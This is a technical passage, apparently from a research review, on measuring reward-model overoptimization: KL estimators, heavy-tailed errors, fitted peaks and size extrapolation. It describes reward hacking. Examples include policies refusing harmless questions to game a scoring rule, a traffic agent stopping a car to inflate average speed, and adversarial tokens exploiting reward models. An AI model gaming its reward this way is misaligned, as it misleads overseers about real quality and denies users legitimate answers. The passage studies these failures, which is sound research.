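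Mixing the two kinds of prompt can shift a whole curve. Suppose half the prompts in a test set have four equally likely answers and half are open-ended. At n = 1,000, the average KL divergence is 3.6 nats instead of 5.9, and d is 1.9 instead of 2.4. Beirami and colleagues propose a better estimate that takes little extra work and also uses the winning output's probability under the reference policy. It gives 1.34 nats for the four-output case. They haven't proved that its average never falls below the true value, though tens of thousands of random numerical tests found no exception. The estimate can be noisy when the best output is so rare that some sets of n draws contain it and others don't.

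Because the formula can only overestimate the amount of optimization, any error it introduces shifts published best-of-n curves to the right. Correcting this would make best-of-n look even more efficient compared with reinforcement learning.

### Estimating KL divergence in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no such formula, so researchers average log ratios over sampled outputs. Gui and colleagues warn that this may be extremely difficult to do accurately with a finite sample because the space of possible texts is so large.

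Even the quantity to average is a choice. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B half the time each, and the optimized policy gives A 90% of the time. The true KL divergence is 0.37 nats. The table shows three quantities that a researcher could average over samples from the optimized policy:

| Quantity | Value for A | Value for B | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(π/π_ref) | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
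| π_ref/π − 1 + log(π/π_ref) | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |
| ½ [log(π/π_ref)]² | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 |

The log ratio is right on average, but a small batch can give a negative estimate, which has no real square root, so d can't be calculated. With 64 samples, its standard error is about 0.08 nats, more than a fifth of the value it estimates. The second quantity is also right on average and is never negative. Half the squared log ratio is a good approximation when the policies are nearly identical, but here it is too low by almost a quarter.

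Rare outputs cause larger errors. Suppose a policy behaves like the reference policy, except that one answer in 1,000 is a particular nonsense string to which the reference policy gives a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰. The true KL divergence is about 0.19 nats. A batch of 256 answers misses the string 77% of the time, giving an estimate of roughly zero, while a batch that contains it once gives about 0.75 nats. If training penalizes the estimate, the policy can also drift towards behavior whose divergence the samples understate, a form of exploitation that Gui and colleagues mention.

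Output length matters because the log ratio of a whole answer is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. A drift of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 200-token answer and 20 nats over a 400-token answer. A policy that learns to write longer answers therefore has a larger total drift even if its drift per token stays the same. Some training logs report the average per token instead. The best-of-n formula applies to whole answers, so comparing it with the per-token figure of 0.05 would make a policy seem to have barely moved when, over 200 tokens, it has drifted as far as best-of-60,000.

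Answer length can also change a great deal without a matching change in the estimated KL divergence. Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogues and Reddit summaries with several methods, using an existing reward model as the judge. Some methods nearly doubled the average answer length to reach a win rate that others achieved with little change in length. The estimated KL divergence captured these differences poorly. Gui and colleagues attribute this to misestimation, but the earlier example of the policy that stops less often suggests another explanation. The true KL divergence can be small even when answers double in length, so an accurate estimate may still not reflect a change that is obvious to readers.

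Researchers may plot a moving average of KL divergence because single-batch estimates are noisy, but this introduces an error that grows with the speed of the drift. Suppose KL divergence grows with the square of the number of steps and reaches 25 nats at step 100. An average over the last 20 steps gives 20.6 nats. If the gold score comes from the policy at step 100, the point belongs at d = √KL = 5 but appears at 4.5. The value of d also depends on the order of averaging. For two prompts with divergences of 1 and 9 nats, averaging before taking the square root gives d = 2.2, while taking the square roots first gives d = 2.

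When a study plots both methods on one axis, the horizontal distance between their curves reflects both a real difference in efficiency and all these errors. The best-of-n values have no noise but may be too high, while the reinforcement learning values are noisy and have a bias that depends on choices papers may not describe. Gao and colleagues give their best-of-n formula but not the estimator behind their reinforcement learning values. Their finding of a large difference probably holds, because correcting the best-of-n formula could only widen it. Small differences in efficiency between methods are much less reliable.

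### Heavy-tailed reward errors

KL divergence has a more basic weakness as a safety limit, because it can stay small when a policy changes only a few outputs. Suppose a developer limits a policy to a KL divergence of 0.1 nats from the reference policy. The policy could copy the reference policy nearly all the time and, with a small probability δ, choose an output whose proxy score is above a high threshold t. If the reference policy produces such outputs with probability q, the KL divergence is at most δ log(1/q), while the average proxy score rises by about δt. Using the full 0.1 nats this way raises the score by about 0.1 × t/log(1/q).

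Whether this is a lot depends on the tail of the score distribution, meaning how quickly high scores become rare. The table gives the gain for a normal distribution, for an exponential one, where q = e⁻ᵗ, and for a heavy-tailed one, where q = e^(−√t):

| Threshold t | Normal | Exponential | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000002 | 0.1 | 100 |

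In the heavy-tailed case, the proxy reward can rise without limit even as the policy changes a smaller and smaller share of its answers, such as one in 100, then one in 10,000. If the extreme scores are errors by the proxy, the extra reward doesn't make the answers any better for people. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when a reward model's error is heavy-tailed, some policies obtain arbitrarily high reward with no more real utility than the reference policy, even under a KL penalty.

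A small KL budget still limits how much behavior can change. By a standard inequality, a policy at KL divergence K from the initial policy can't change the probability of any event by more than √(K/2). At 0.1 nats, that is 22 percentage points. If the human objective scores every output between −1 and 1, the average score can then fall by at most 0.45. This guarantee fails if a single output can be extremely harmful, and it rules nothing out at 2 nats or more, where the limit on the change in probability reaches 100 percentage points. Most curves in overoptimization studies extend well beyond 2 nats.

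With light-tailed errors, a KL budget can limit the damage at larger distances too. If the proxy's error is normally distributed over the reference policy's outputs with standard deviation σ, optimization within a KL budget of K can raise the average error by at most σ√(2K). With σ = 0.5 and K = 2, the limit is one point, so a policy that has gained 1.5 proxy points must have gained at least 0.5 points on the human objective. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with light-tailed error, the best policies under weaker and weaker KL penalties achieve arbitrarily high utility. But even when errors are light-tailed, quality can decline if the error grows where quality falls, as when a proxy keeps rewarding length after answers have become too long. Their result can only hold for errors without this pattern, such as errors that are independent of quality.

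Kwa and colleagues adapted a search method to probe the tails of real reward models' scores and found them consistent with light-tailed error. This is mildly reassuring, though they caution that future sources of reward may differ. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, and they had to make the tails heavier artificially in one experiment. In another, they obtained heavy-tailed scores by using adversarial token sequences to exploit the models' own weaknesses. A reward model can therefore look light-tailed on ordinary text and still have extreme errors that a strong optimizer could find.

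Best-of-n is much less able to make rare outputs common, because it can't make any output more than n times as probable. If the reference policy produces a certain kind of output once in a billion answers, best-of-1,000 produces it at most once in a million. This makes n a meaningful safety limit. The equivalent number of nats isn't one, because another policy with the same KL divergence as best-of-1,000 (5.9 nats by the formula) could produce that output in 31% of its answers.

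Heavy tails also weaken the case for d, because the square root is the natural scale only for rewards with roughly normal tails. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best proxy score among n draws grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. Going from n = 10 to n = 10,000 multiplies log n by four, so the limit on the score doubles for θ = 2, which covers the normal distribution, but rises sixteenfold for θ = 1/2.

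### Chi-squared divergence

A measure that penalizes rare outputs more heavily can give stronger guarantees. Zhang and colleagues show that limiting Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence, also limits how far the average proxy score can rise under heavy tails. Limiting the proxy score doesn't ensure that people benefit. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee about the true reward.

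Their argument starts from the correlation r between the proxy and true rewards over the reference policy's outputs. Put both on a scale where the standard deviation is one. The proxy reward p is then r times the true reward h plus √(1 − r²) times an error e that is uncorrelated with h and also has a standard deviation of one. As with any score, the average gain in e from optimization is its covariance with the probability ratio w = π/π_ref. A covariance can't exceed the product of the standard deviations, and the variance of w is the chi-squared divergence χ². The error can therefore rise by at most √χ², which gives

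$$\text{gain in } h \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{gain in } p - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

This holds for heavy-tailed errors too, as long as their variance is finite. Best-of-n shows how cautious it is. If no single output has a noticeable probability, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The table assumes a correlation of 0.8 and normally distributed proxy scores:

| n | KL divergence | χ² | Gain in p | Guaranteed gain in h | Gain in h if errors are normal and independent |
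|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 1.54 | 0.37 | 1.23 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 9.3 | 1.87 | 0.05 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 49 | 2.51 | −2.1 | 2.01 |

The guarantee stops holding soon after 20 draws, but the real gain may continue far beyond that. A developer who used the guarantee as a stopping rule would give up much of the available improvement to protect against the worst possible error. The rule also requires knowing the correlation with the true reward. Researchers can measure the correlation with a gold model instead, but then the guarantee covers only the gold score.

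Chi-squared divergence doesn't help with comparing methods. A policy that always chooses the first of two equally likely phrasings in 20 places has a χ² of about a million, even though none of those changes matter. It is also harder to estimate than KL divergence, since a few outputs with very large probability ratios can dominate the average.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared chi-squared and KL divergence as penalties in their language-model experiment, with five training runs for each setting. At the best penalty strength for each, the median true reward was 16.94 for chi-squared (standard deviation 0.07) and 16.81 for KL divergence (standard deviation 0.27). Given those standard deviations, the difference in medians could easily be due to chance. The smaller spread under chi-squared is more interesting, but it is also based on only five runs.

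Their other environments show that the choice between comparing individual actions and comparing the situations they lead to can matter more than the choice of formula. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, so that its individual choices stay close, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The reference policy had a true reward of about −73,000. The best runs that penalized differences in individual actions did no better, at −73,000 with KL divergence and −75,000 with chi-squared. Penalizing differences in the combinations of situation and action that the policy reached raised the reward to −49,000 and −48,000. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single answer, but for an agent that acts over many steps, a small divergence in each action can accompany a large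 change in the situations it reaches.

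## Fitting a curve and locating its peak

After measuring gold reward at many distances from the reference policy, researchers usually fit a formula and report where it peaks. A reported peak can be misleading if the formula is wrong, if the data stop too early, or if the highest measured score was partly luck. The peak's location is also only one of the things people want to know about overoptimization.

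### Three quantities with one name

Papers use "overoptimization" for at least three quantities. One is a fall in gold reward while proxy reward rises, which is how Aouad and colleagues define it. Another is the gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues rely on this gap, as well as the position of the peak, when they conclude that a larger policy doesn't overoptimize more. The third is how far a policy's gold reward falls below that of the best attainable policy, such as the best one at the same KL divergence. Coste and colleagues use a looser definition that only requires proxy gains to stop improving the true reward.

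These quantities can disagree completely. In this invented example, three runs start from zero on a common scale, and the best attainable gold reward is 1.5:

| Run | Highest gold | Final proxy | Final gold | Fall in gold | Proxy–gold gap | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

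Only run A declines. Run B has by far the largest gap, yet its final policy is the best of the three. Run C has almost no gap but the worst policy.

Such disagreement occurred in Gao and colleagues' experiments with a KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, the penalty increased overoptimization as measured by the gap but left it unchanged as measured by gold reward. The team switched the penalty off in all other experiments, citing the larger gap.

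A widening gap also doesn't show how much quality has fallen. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a policy trained on rubric scores, which are scores for how well its answers met written criteria. On medical questions, the policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points, but only about 3 of those 15 points came from the fall in gold score, and the rest came from the rise in proxy score.

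The shortfall is the hardest to measure because it requires knowing what a better policy could have achieved. For best-of-n, a simple benchmark is to select from the same n outputs by gold score instead of proxy score. Without such a benchmark, a cautious stopping rule can look better than it is. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a rule that prevents any fall in true reward, provided the true reward function is within a given angle of the proxy. The angle measures how much the two differ. The paper notes that stopping early can also sacrifice true reward. This happens if true reward would have kept rising, so a rule that prevents any fall can still increase the shortfall.

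### How the choice of units changes the gap

The gap is the only one of the three that depends on the proxy's units. Wahi (2026) describes a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. The constant creates a gap even though the proxy ranks every output correctly.

Suppose run B's raw proxy score rose from 5 to 11 and its raw gold score from −1 to 0.1. Its final gap depends on what the researchers do next:

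| Treatment | Final proxy | Final gold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 11.0 | 0.1 | 10.9 |
| Both centred on the reference policy | 6.0 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Centred, proxy multiplied by 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Centred, proxy multiplied by 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

With the last treatment, run B's gap is smaller than run A's, which was 0.5. Centring removes an arbitrary starting difference, but the ranking of the two runs still depends on the multiplier.

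Gao and colleagues chose each multiplier using a fixed validation set. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, instead estimates one from the first 10% of training. With p for the smoothed proxy reward and r for the smoothed true reward, its "regret gap" at step t is

$$RG_t = [p(t) - p(0)] - a\,[r(t) - r(0)]$$

where a is the slope of proxy reward against true reward during the warm-up. The name is confusing, since "regret" usually means a shortfall from the best policy. The method also assumes that the two rewards move in step during the warm-up. If the proxy already rises by two points for every real point, a is 2, and the regret gap stays at zero for as long as the proxy keeps overstating progress twofold. This makes it a measure of how the proxy gets worse during training, and it leaves out errors that were present from the start.

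Wen and colleagues instead measure the "degree of overoptimization" as the expected gold reward divided by the expected proxy reward after normalization, so a lower value means more overoptimization. It is 0.64 for run A, 0.37 for run B and 0.75 for run C. This ratio doesn't show that run C's policy is poor either.

Averages can also hide errors in the highest-scoring outputs. An average gap of 0.1 could mean that the proxy overrates every output by 0.1, or one output in a hundred by 10. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) therefore standardizes the scores and compares their whole distributions. For most studies, it is enough to follow Wahi's advice to report the proxy and true rewards separately and, if a gap is useful, to also report how much it has changed since the start.

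### Where the fitted curves peak

A smooth curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the fitted gold reward is αd − βd², with slope α − 2βd, so the peak is at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)^2$$

where K = d² is the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward is αd − βd log d, with slope α − β − β log d. The peak is at

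$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad K = e^{2(\alpha/\beta - 1)}$$

Both positions depend only on the ratio α/β, but in reinforcement learning the ratio is in an exponent. Small errors in the fit can therefore move the peak a long way:

| Position of the peak | α/β = 3 | α/β = 3.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, d | 1.50 | 1.65 | +10% |
| Best-of-n, nats | 2.25 | 2.72 | +21% |
| Reinforcement learning, d | 7.4 | 10.0 | +35% |
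| Reinforcement learning, nats | 55 | 99 | +82% |

Missing the peak by this much loses little of the gain, because the curve is flat near the top. At x times the peak distance, the reinforcement learning curve is at x(1 − log x) of its maximum. If the true ratio is 3 and the fit gives 3.3, a developer who stops at the fitted peak gets 94% of the maximum gain. If the fit is too low by 0.3 instead, the developer gets 96%.

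When errors are larger, overestimating the ratio does more harm than underestimating it. If the true ratio is 4 and the fit gives 3, the developer stops too early but still gets 74% of the maximum gain. With a true ratio of 3 and a fitted ratio of 4, the developer continues past the peak until the entire gain has disappeared. Stopping before the estimated peak is therefore safer when the fit is uncertain.

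The flat top also makes the peak hard to find, since a little noise can make a point far from the peak look best. Noise alone can easily put the measured peaks of two reinforcement learning runs tens of nats apart or make them nearly match.

### How Gao and colleagues chose their formulas

Gao and colleagues chose their formulas by trying out candidates on the same curves that the paper reports. A good fit to those curves is therefore only weak evidence for the formulas, because a formula that fitted badly wouldn't have been in the paper.

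The appendix describes two alternatives to the logarithmic formula for reinforcement learning. One replaces log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope at the origin finite but extrapolates much worse. The other is a power law, d(α − βd^γ), whose extra parameter γ was small in the best fits. For small γ, d^γ is close to 1 + γ log d, so the power law approximates the logarithmic formula. The best-of-n formula is the same power law with γ = 1. A different shape from the best-of-n curve therefore fit the reinforcement learning runs better, which is some evidence for the logarithm.

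The logarithmic formula has an infinite slope at the origin. This is a defect, but it probably has little effect on the peak. If gold scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, no policy can gain more than √2 × d. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the formula exceeds this limit only below d = 0.000015. Points near the origin could still distort the fitted coefficients, so researchers should refit the curve without points below some small distance and check whether the peak moves.

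The team also left out its two smallest proxies, which had near-chance accuracy and did not fit the trend. A minimum accuracy is a sensible requirement if researchers set it in advance, but poor fit to the trend is a bad reason to exclude a model when the study is testing whether the trend exists. The paper discloses the exclusion, but the smooth coefficients describe only proxies with accuracy clearly above chance.

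The scaling laws can forecast gold reward but not the proxy–gold gap, because the team found no formula that fitted the proxy scores satisfactorily. Even for best-of-n, where the proxy curve looks almost straight against d, a straight line did not fit well. The team's proxy fits ran too low at large distances, so a forecast based on them would probably underestimate the gap there.

### What the advance prediction supports

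The strongest evidence for the best-of-n formula is that the team chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted gold reward up to n = 60,000. This raised the upper end of the range from d = 2.4 to d = 3.2.

Increasing n from 1,000 to 60,000 raises d by only 30%, but that can be enough to separate formulas that look alike at smaller n. For example, the best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25 and a logarithmic curve with α = 0.785 and β = 0.43 differ by at most about 0.03 between n = 10 and n = 1,000. At n = 60,000, the first gives a gold reward of 0.66 and the second gives 0.92. If the real curves bend about as much as this best-of-n curve, the test could have failed, so its success is informative.

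The points on such a curve aren't independent, however, because the team drew one large pool of outputs for each prompt and used it to estimate the scores at every smaller n. This reduces noise efficiently, but an unusual pool shifts neighboring points together, so a smooth curve can still be inaccurate.

The prediction supports the best-of-n formula for this policy, these prompts and this gold model. It doesn't test whether people would see the same decline, because the gold model scored the new outputs too. It also doesn't extend to reinforcement learning, where the team fitted the coefficients to the part of each run with low KL divergence and compared the resulting curve with the rest. That comparison is a useful test of whether the coefficients are stable, but it isn't an advance prediction, because the team had already used complete runs to choose the formula.

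### Direct alignment algorithms

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested the reinforcement learning formula on direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A penalty setting controls how far the policy can move from the reference policy.

The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs. It tried three algorithms, each at seven penalty strengths. On 256 prompts, it measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset. Because there was no separate proxy score to subtract, the team looked for a fall in this win rate as KL divergence grew.

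The win rate usually rose and then fell, both across penalty strengths and within single training runs. Policies with weak penalties often did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The largest model showed little or no decline with one of the algorithms, identity preference optimization (IPO).

The reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. This sounds like strong support for the logarithm, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The comparison mainly shows that d is a better horizontal axis than KL divergence for these data. It doesn't settle which formula is right, and the choice can change the peak considerably, as two invented curves show:

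| d | KL divergence (nats) | d(0.3 − 0.1 log d) | d(0.285 − 0.03d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0.74 | 0.47 |

From 4 to 25 nats, the logarithmic and quadratic curves differ by at most about 0.02, but the logarithmic curve peaks at 55 nats and the quadratic at 23. If gold scores have a standard deviation of one, the average of 2,500 outputs has a standard error of 0.02, so the curves could be hard to tell apart over this range even in a careful study. Researchers who report a fitted peak should also report the peak from the next-best formula.

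### Peaks at the edge of the data

The highest point on a curve may not be a peak if it is also the last point measured. Raychev and colleagues trained story-writing policies against learned judges, and their main runs lasted about 460 steps. The six configurations with the highest-rated policies all reached their best rating at step 420 or later, two of them at step 460. Those two ratings were the last ones measured, and longer training might have raised them.

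Aouad and colleagues take the highest gold reward on a grid of n that ends at 8,192. If gold reward is still rising there, the recorded maximum is too low. This is most likely for proxies trained on the most data, whose peaks should come latest, so a fixed limit on n can affect the choice between rival laws for the number of comparisons. The estimates are also noisiest at the largest n, because the team drew 8,192 outputs per prompt, so each of the 128 prompts has only one winner there.

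Peaks can also fall between the first measured points. If a policy does best at the first stage after the start, the true peak could be anywhere between the start and the second stage.

A study can address this by continuing to optimize until gold reward has clearly fallen, and by measuring more densely around the apparent peak. According to the fitted formulas, gold reward is 10% below its maximum at 1.7 times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and at 2.2 times for reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning run that peaks at 55 nats would therefore have to continue to about 120 nats to show a 10% drop. If that takes too much compute, the study should report the peak as "at least" the last measured distance and leave it out of any fit that treats it as an exact value.

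### Picking the best checkpoint

The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose a run has several saved checkpoints, all equally good, and each measured score has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. On average, the highest score exceeds the true score by 1.2s for five checkpoints, 1.5s for ten and 2.2s for 47. The bias is smaller when some checkpoints are clearly worse than others or when their errors are positively correlated.

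Taking the highest noisy score as the peak can also distort comparisons between methods. In a tournament with 47 checkpoints per run, noise of 20 Elo points would raise the measured peak by up to 44 points, and noise of 60 would raise it by up to 133. The noisier method could therefore appear to lead by 89 points when there is no difference. In Rafailov and colleagues' study, a win rate near 50% on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If seven penalty strengths worked equally well, the best would appear about 4 points better than it is, or less if sharing the same prompts made their errors correlated.

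Reporting only the last checkpoint avoids the selection but leaves the noise. Raychev and colleagues compared policies with 4 billion parameters trained on the verdicts of two thinking judges of the same size, one trained on gold labels and one off the shelf:

| Gold rating of the policy | Trained judge | Off-the-shelf judge |
|---|---|---|
| Highest in the run | 803 | 542 |
| Step 450 | 577 | 414 |
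| Step 460 | 502 | 542 |

The trained judge's policy leads at the peak and at step 450, but the other policy leads at step 460. One checkpoint is not enough to decide which judge is better at the end of training.

Averaging over several checkpoints is more stable. Raychev and colleagues also averaged each run's five highest ratings, which reduced the mean lead of answer-only judges from 126 to 107 points. This average still uses only high scores, so it reduces the bias without removing it. *Rubric Dropout* reports the peak beside an average over steps 400 to 600, whether or not scores were high at those steps. For the medical run, the two figures are 31.2% and 28.2%. For a science run, they are 67.5% and 50.4%, so anyone who saw only the peak would miss most of the decline.

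Researchers can estimate how good the best checkpoint is by choosing it on one half of the prompts and scoring it on the other half. The noise that raised its score on the first half doesn't affect its score on the second. The chosen checkpoint may not be the true best, but its reported score is unbiased.

### Too few training runs

Each line in Raychev and colleagues' main comparison is a single training run, so a difference between two lines could come from the judges or from the random seed. Measuring each curve more precisely, with more prompts and more gold comparisons, can't separate these two causes.

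A few repeated runs are enough to reveal large variation but give only a rough average. With three runs, a 95% interval for the average extends 2.5 times the observed standard deviation to either side, compared with 1.2 times for five runs and 0.7 times for ten. Repeating every condition ten times would take a lot of compute, so researchers can instead repeat two or three representative conditions five times each and use the spread within each as a guide for the rest. They should find the peak in each run before averaging, because the peak of an average curve can hide large differences between runs.

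Published intervals often leave out this variation. Raychev and colleagues resampled the recorded wins and losses 200 times, recalculating the ratings and choosing the best checkpoint again each time, but they didn't retrain any policy or generate new outputs. When the policy and judges had 4 billion parameters, answer-only judges led by 135 points, with a 95% interval from 49 to 241, which corresponds to a standard error of about 49 points. If retraining typically changed each policy's peak rating by 50 points, the standard error of the lead would rise to 86, and the interval would run from about −34 to 304. The 50 is a guess, but moderate variation would be enough to make the result inconclusive.

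An interval for a fitted peak should include every source of variation that the conclusion is meant to cover. For a claim about a training method, researchers would retrain the proxy and the policy, generate new outputs on new prompts, and refit the curve for each repetition. They should report the resulting range of peak positions in nats, because a seemingly small error in α/β can nearly double the position of a reinforcement learning peak. If they can resample only the prompts, they should say that the interval applies to those trained models.

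## Narrow ranges of model size

Most overoptimization studies train small models, and the peaks they fit describe models of those sizes. Gao and colleagues' largest proxy had 3 billion parameters, so a model with one trillion parameters would be about 330 times larger. Applying their results to such a model assumes that the trend with size continues far outside the measured range.

Besides the gold-model experiments, three studies of related failures varied model size. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) used small networks trained on simulated tasks such as controlling traffic. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images, and mostly scored their answers with simple rules instead of a reward model. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used two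 small policies trained on school mathematics, with other language models judging their solutions.

The table gives the smallest and largest models in each study, with the number of sizes in parentheses.

| Study | Proxy | Policy | Gold standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Hand-written formulas | Small networks, sizes varying 100- to 10,000-fold | Hand-written formulas |
| Bai and colleagues | 13 million–52 billion (7) | Grew with the proxy | Reward models trained on the other half of the data |
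| Gao and colleagues | 3 million–3 billion (several) | 1.2 and 6 billion (2) | 6 billion |
| Coste and colleagues | 7 million–1.3 billion (3) | 1.4 billion (1) | 7 billion |
| Rafailov and colleagues | None | 1–6.9 billion (3) | GPT-4 |
| Raychev and colleagues | 0.6–14 billion (5) | 0.6–8 billion (4) | 32 billion |
| Aouad and colleagues | 0.6–4 billion (3) | One fixed pool of outputs | 70 billion |
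| Wang | 0.6–8 billion (6) | 0.5 and 1.5 billion (2) | Answer key |
| Yao and colleagues | Mostly rules | 2–32 billion (4) | 235 billion |

Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models span a thousandfold range in size, but their two policies differ only fivefold. Among the language-model studies that varied policy size while keeping the scoring fixed, Yao and colleagues covered the widest range, at sixteenfold.

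### Why the ranges stay narrow

In the standard design, the gold model is larger than every proxy, which limits how large the proxies can be. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 3 billion. Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter gold model but tested proxies only up to 4 billion. Peak gold reward still grew with the square root of log M at that size, with an R² of 0.972 for best-of-n. A laboratory can't test its largest model as a proxy this way, because it has no larger model to use as gold. An answer key like Wang's removes this limit, but only for tasks with known answers.

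Very small proxies don't usefully extend the range, because a proxy near chance, like the two smallest that Gao and colleagues trained, gives the policy little to gain.

The number of training runs is a further limit, because each policy size must be trained separately against each proxy. For each kind of judge, Raychev and colleagues ran eight of the 20 possible combinations of five judge sizes and four policy sizes. They paired every judge size with a 4-billion-parameter policy, and every policy size with a 4-billion-parameter judge.

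### Extrapolating to a trillion parameters

Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models span three factors of ten in parameter count, and one trillion parameters is another two and a half factors of ten above the largest. A forecast for a trillion-parameter proxy therefore extends the trend, on a logarithmic scale, by more than four-fifths of the measured range. For a trillion-parameter policy, the extension is more than three times the measured range.

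The proxy trend has a further problem. If β keeps shrinking in line with the logarithm of proxy size, as it roughly did in Gao and colleagues' fits (with the amount of training data held fixed), it eventually reaches zero, and the best-of-n formula then has no peak. Suppose α stays at 1 while β falls from 0.55 at 3 million parameters to 0.25 at 3 billion. These invented numbers could continue in several ways:

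| How β changes above 3 billion parameters | β at one trillion | Peak for best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 0.1 with each tenfold increase | −0.002 | None |
| Falls by 23% with each tenfold increase | 0.13 | 9.5 million draws |
| Stops falling | 0.25 | 148 draws |

A developer could conclude that the proxy is safe under any amount of optimization or that quality starts to fall after 148 draws. The first two rules differ by at most 0.03 between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, so noisy estimates of β might not distinguish them.

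### What two sizes cannot show

Measurements at two policy sizes can show a difference but not the shape of a trend. Any steadily rising or falling curve with two adjustable coefficients can usually be made to pass exactly through two points, so a good fit is no evidence for the curve. Suppose gold reward peaked at 50 nats for the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and at 48 for the 6-billion-parameter one. At least two rules fit these measurements exactly. If the peak drops by 2 nats with every fivefold increase in size, it is still at about 42 nats for a trillion-parameter policy. If it drops in proportion to the number of parameters added, it reaches zero at about 121 billion parameters.

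A third model size can show whether the trend bends between the measured sizes, but Yao and colleagues' results show why even three may be too few. Their simplest scoring rule gave points for refusing risky requests and answering harmless ones, without checking what the answer said. A 235-billion-parameter model then judged which outputs were reward hacking, such as refusals of harmless questions. The hacking rate was 42.6% for the 2-billion-parameter policy, 33.2% at 4 billion, 19.1% at 8 billion and 18.3% at 32 billion. A straight line through the first three rates, plotted against the logarithm of size, predicts an impossible rate of about −4% at 32 billion. With 320 test questions, the drop from 19.1% to 18.3% is well within sampling error, so most of the improvement may have ended by 8 billion parameters.

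Increasing model size also did little to fix the reward. At 32 billion parameters, the judging model still scored 54.9% of the outputs below the same model's outputs from before reinforcement learning. Adding a term to the reward for word overlap with a reference answer cut this share to 26.4% and the hacking rate to 11.9%.

Thresholds are harder to find than bends because researchers must test model sizes on both sides of a threshold without knowing in advance where it is. Pan and colleagues found early evidence of thresholds by testing nine hand-written proxy rewards, each paired with a known true reward, in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game. In five of the nine pairs, the true reward fell as agents became more capable, and in four of those five it fell abruptly at some network size.

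In one traffic task, the true goal was to keep the average commute short, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a highway with little disruption, while larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp. Cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose, but the average commute became longer because the stopped car never arrived. An experiment with two networks, both too small to find this strategy, would have missed the problem.

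These were small networks trained on simulated tasks, so the results don't indicate whether a language model has a threshold or where it might be. The effect of size was also the opposite of that in Yao and colleagues' experiment, where larger policies exploited the reward less. One plausible reason is that only a capable network can discover the strategy of stopping the car, while a model of any size can learn to refuse too often, and larger pretrained models have better answers available.

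### Do larger policies overoptimize sooner?

Studies disagree about whether larger policies overoptimize sooner, partly because they measure different things:

| Study | Proxy | Smaller policy | Larger policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 12 million | 1.2 billion: gold peak at some KL divergence | 6 billion: peak at almost the same KL divergence |
| Raychev and colleagues | 4 billion, thinking | 4 billion: gold peak near step 320 | 8 billion: peak near step 130 |
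| Raychev and colleagues | 4 billion, answer-only | 4 billion: gold peak at step 420 | 8 billion: peak at step 450 |
| Wang | 3 billion (Qwen) | 0.5 billion: exploitation begins near step 17 | 1.5 billion: begins near step 23 |
| Wang | 7 billion (Qwen) | 0.5 billion: exploitation begins near step 49 | 1.5 billion: begins near step 45 |

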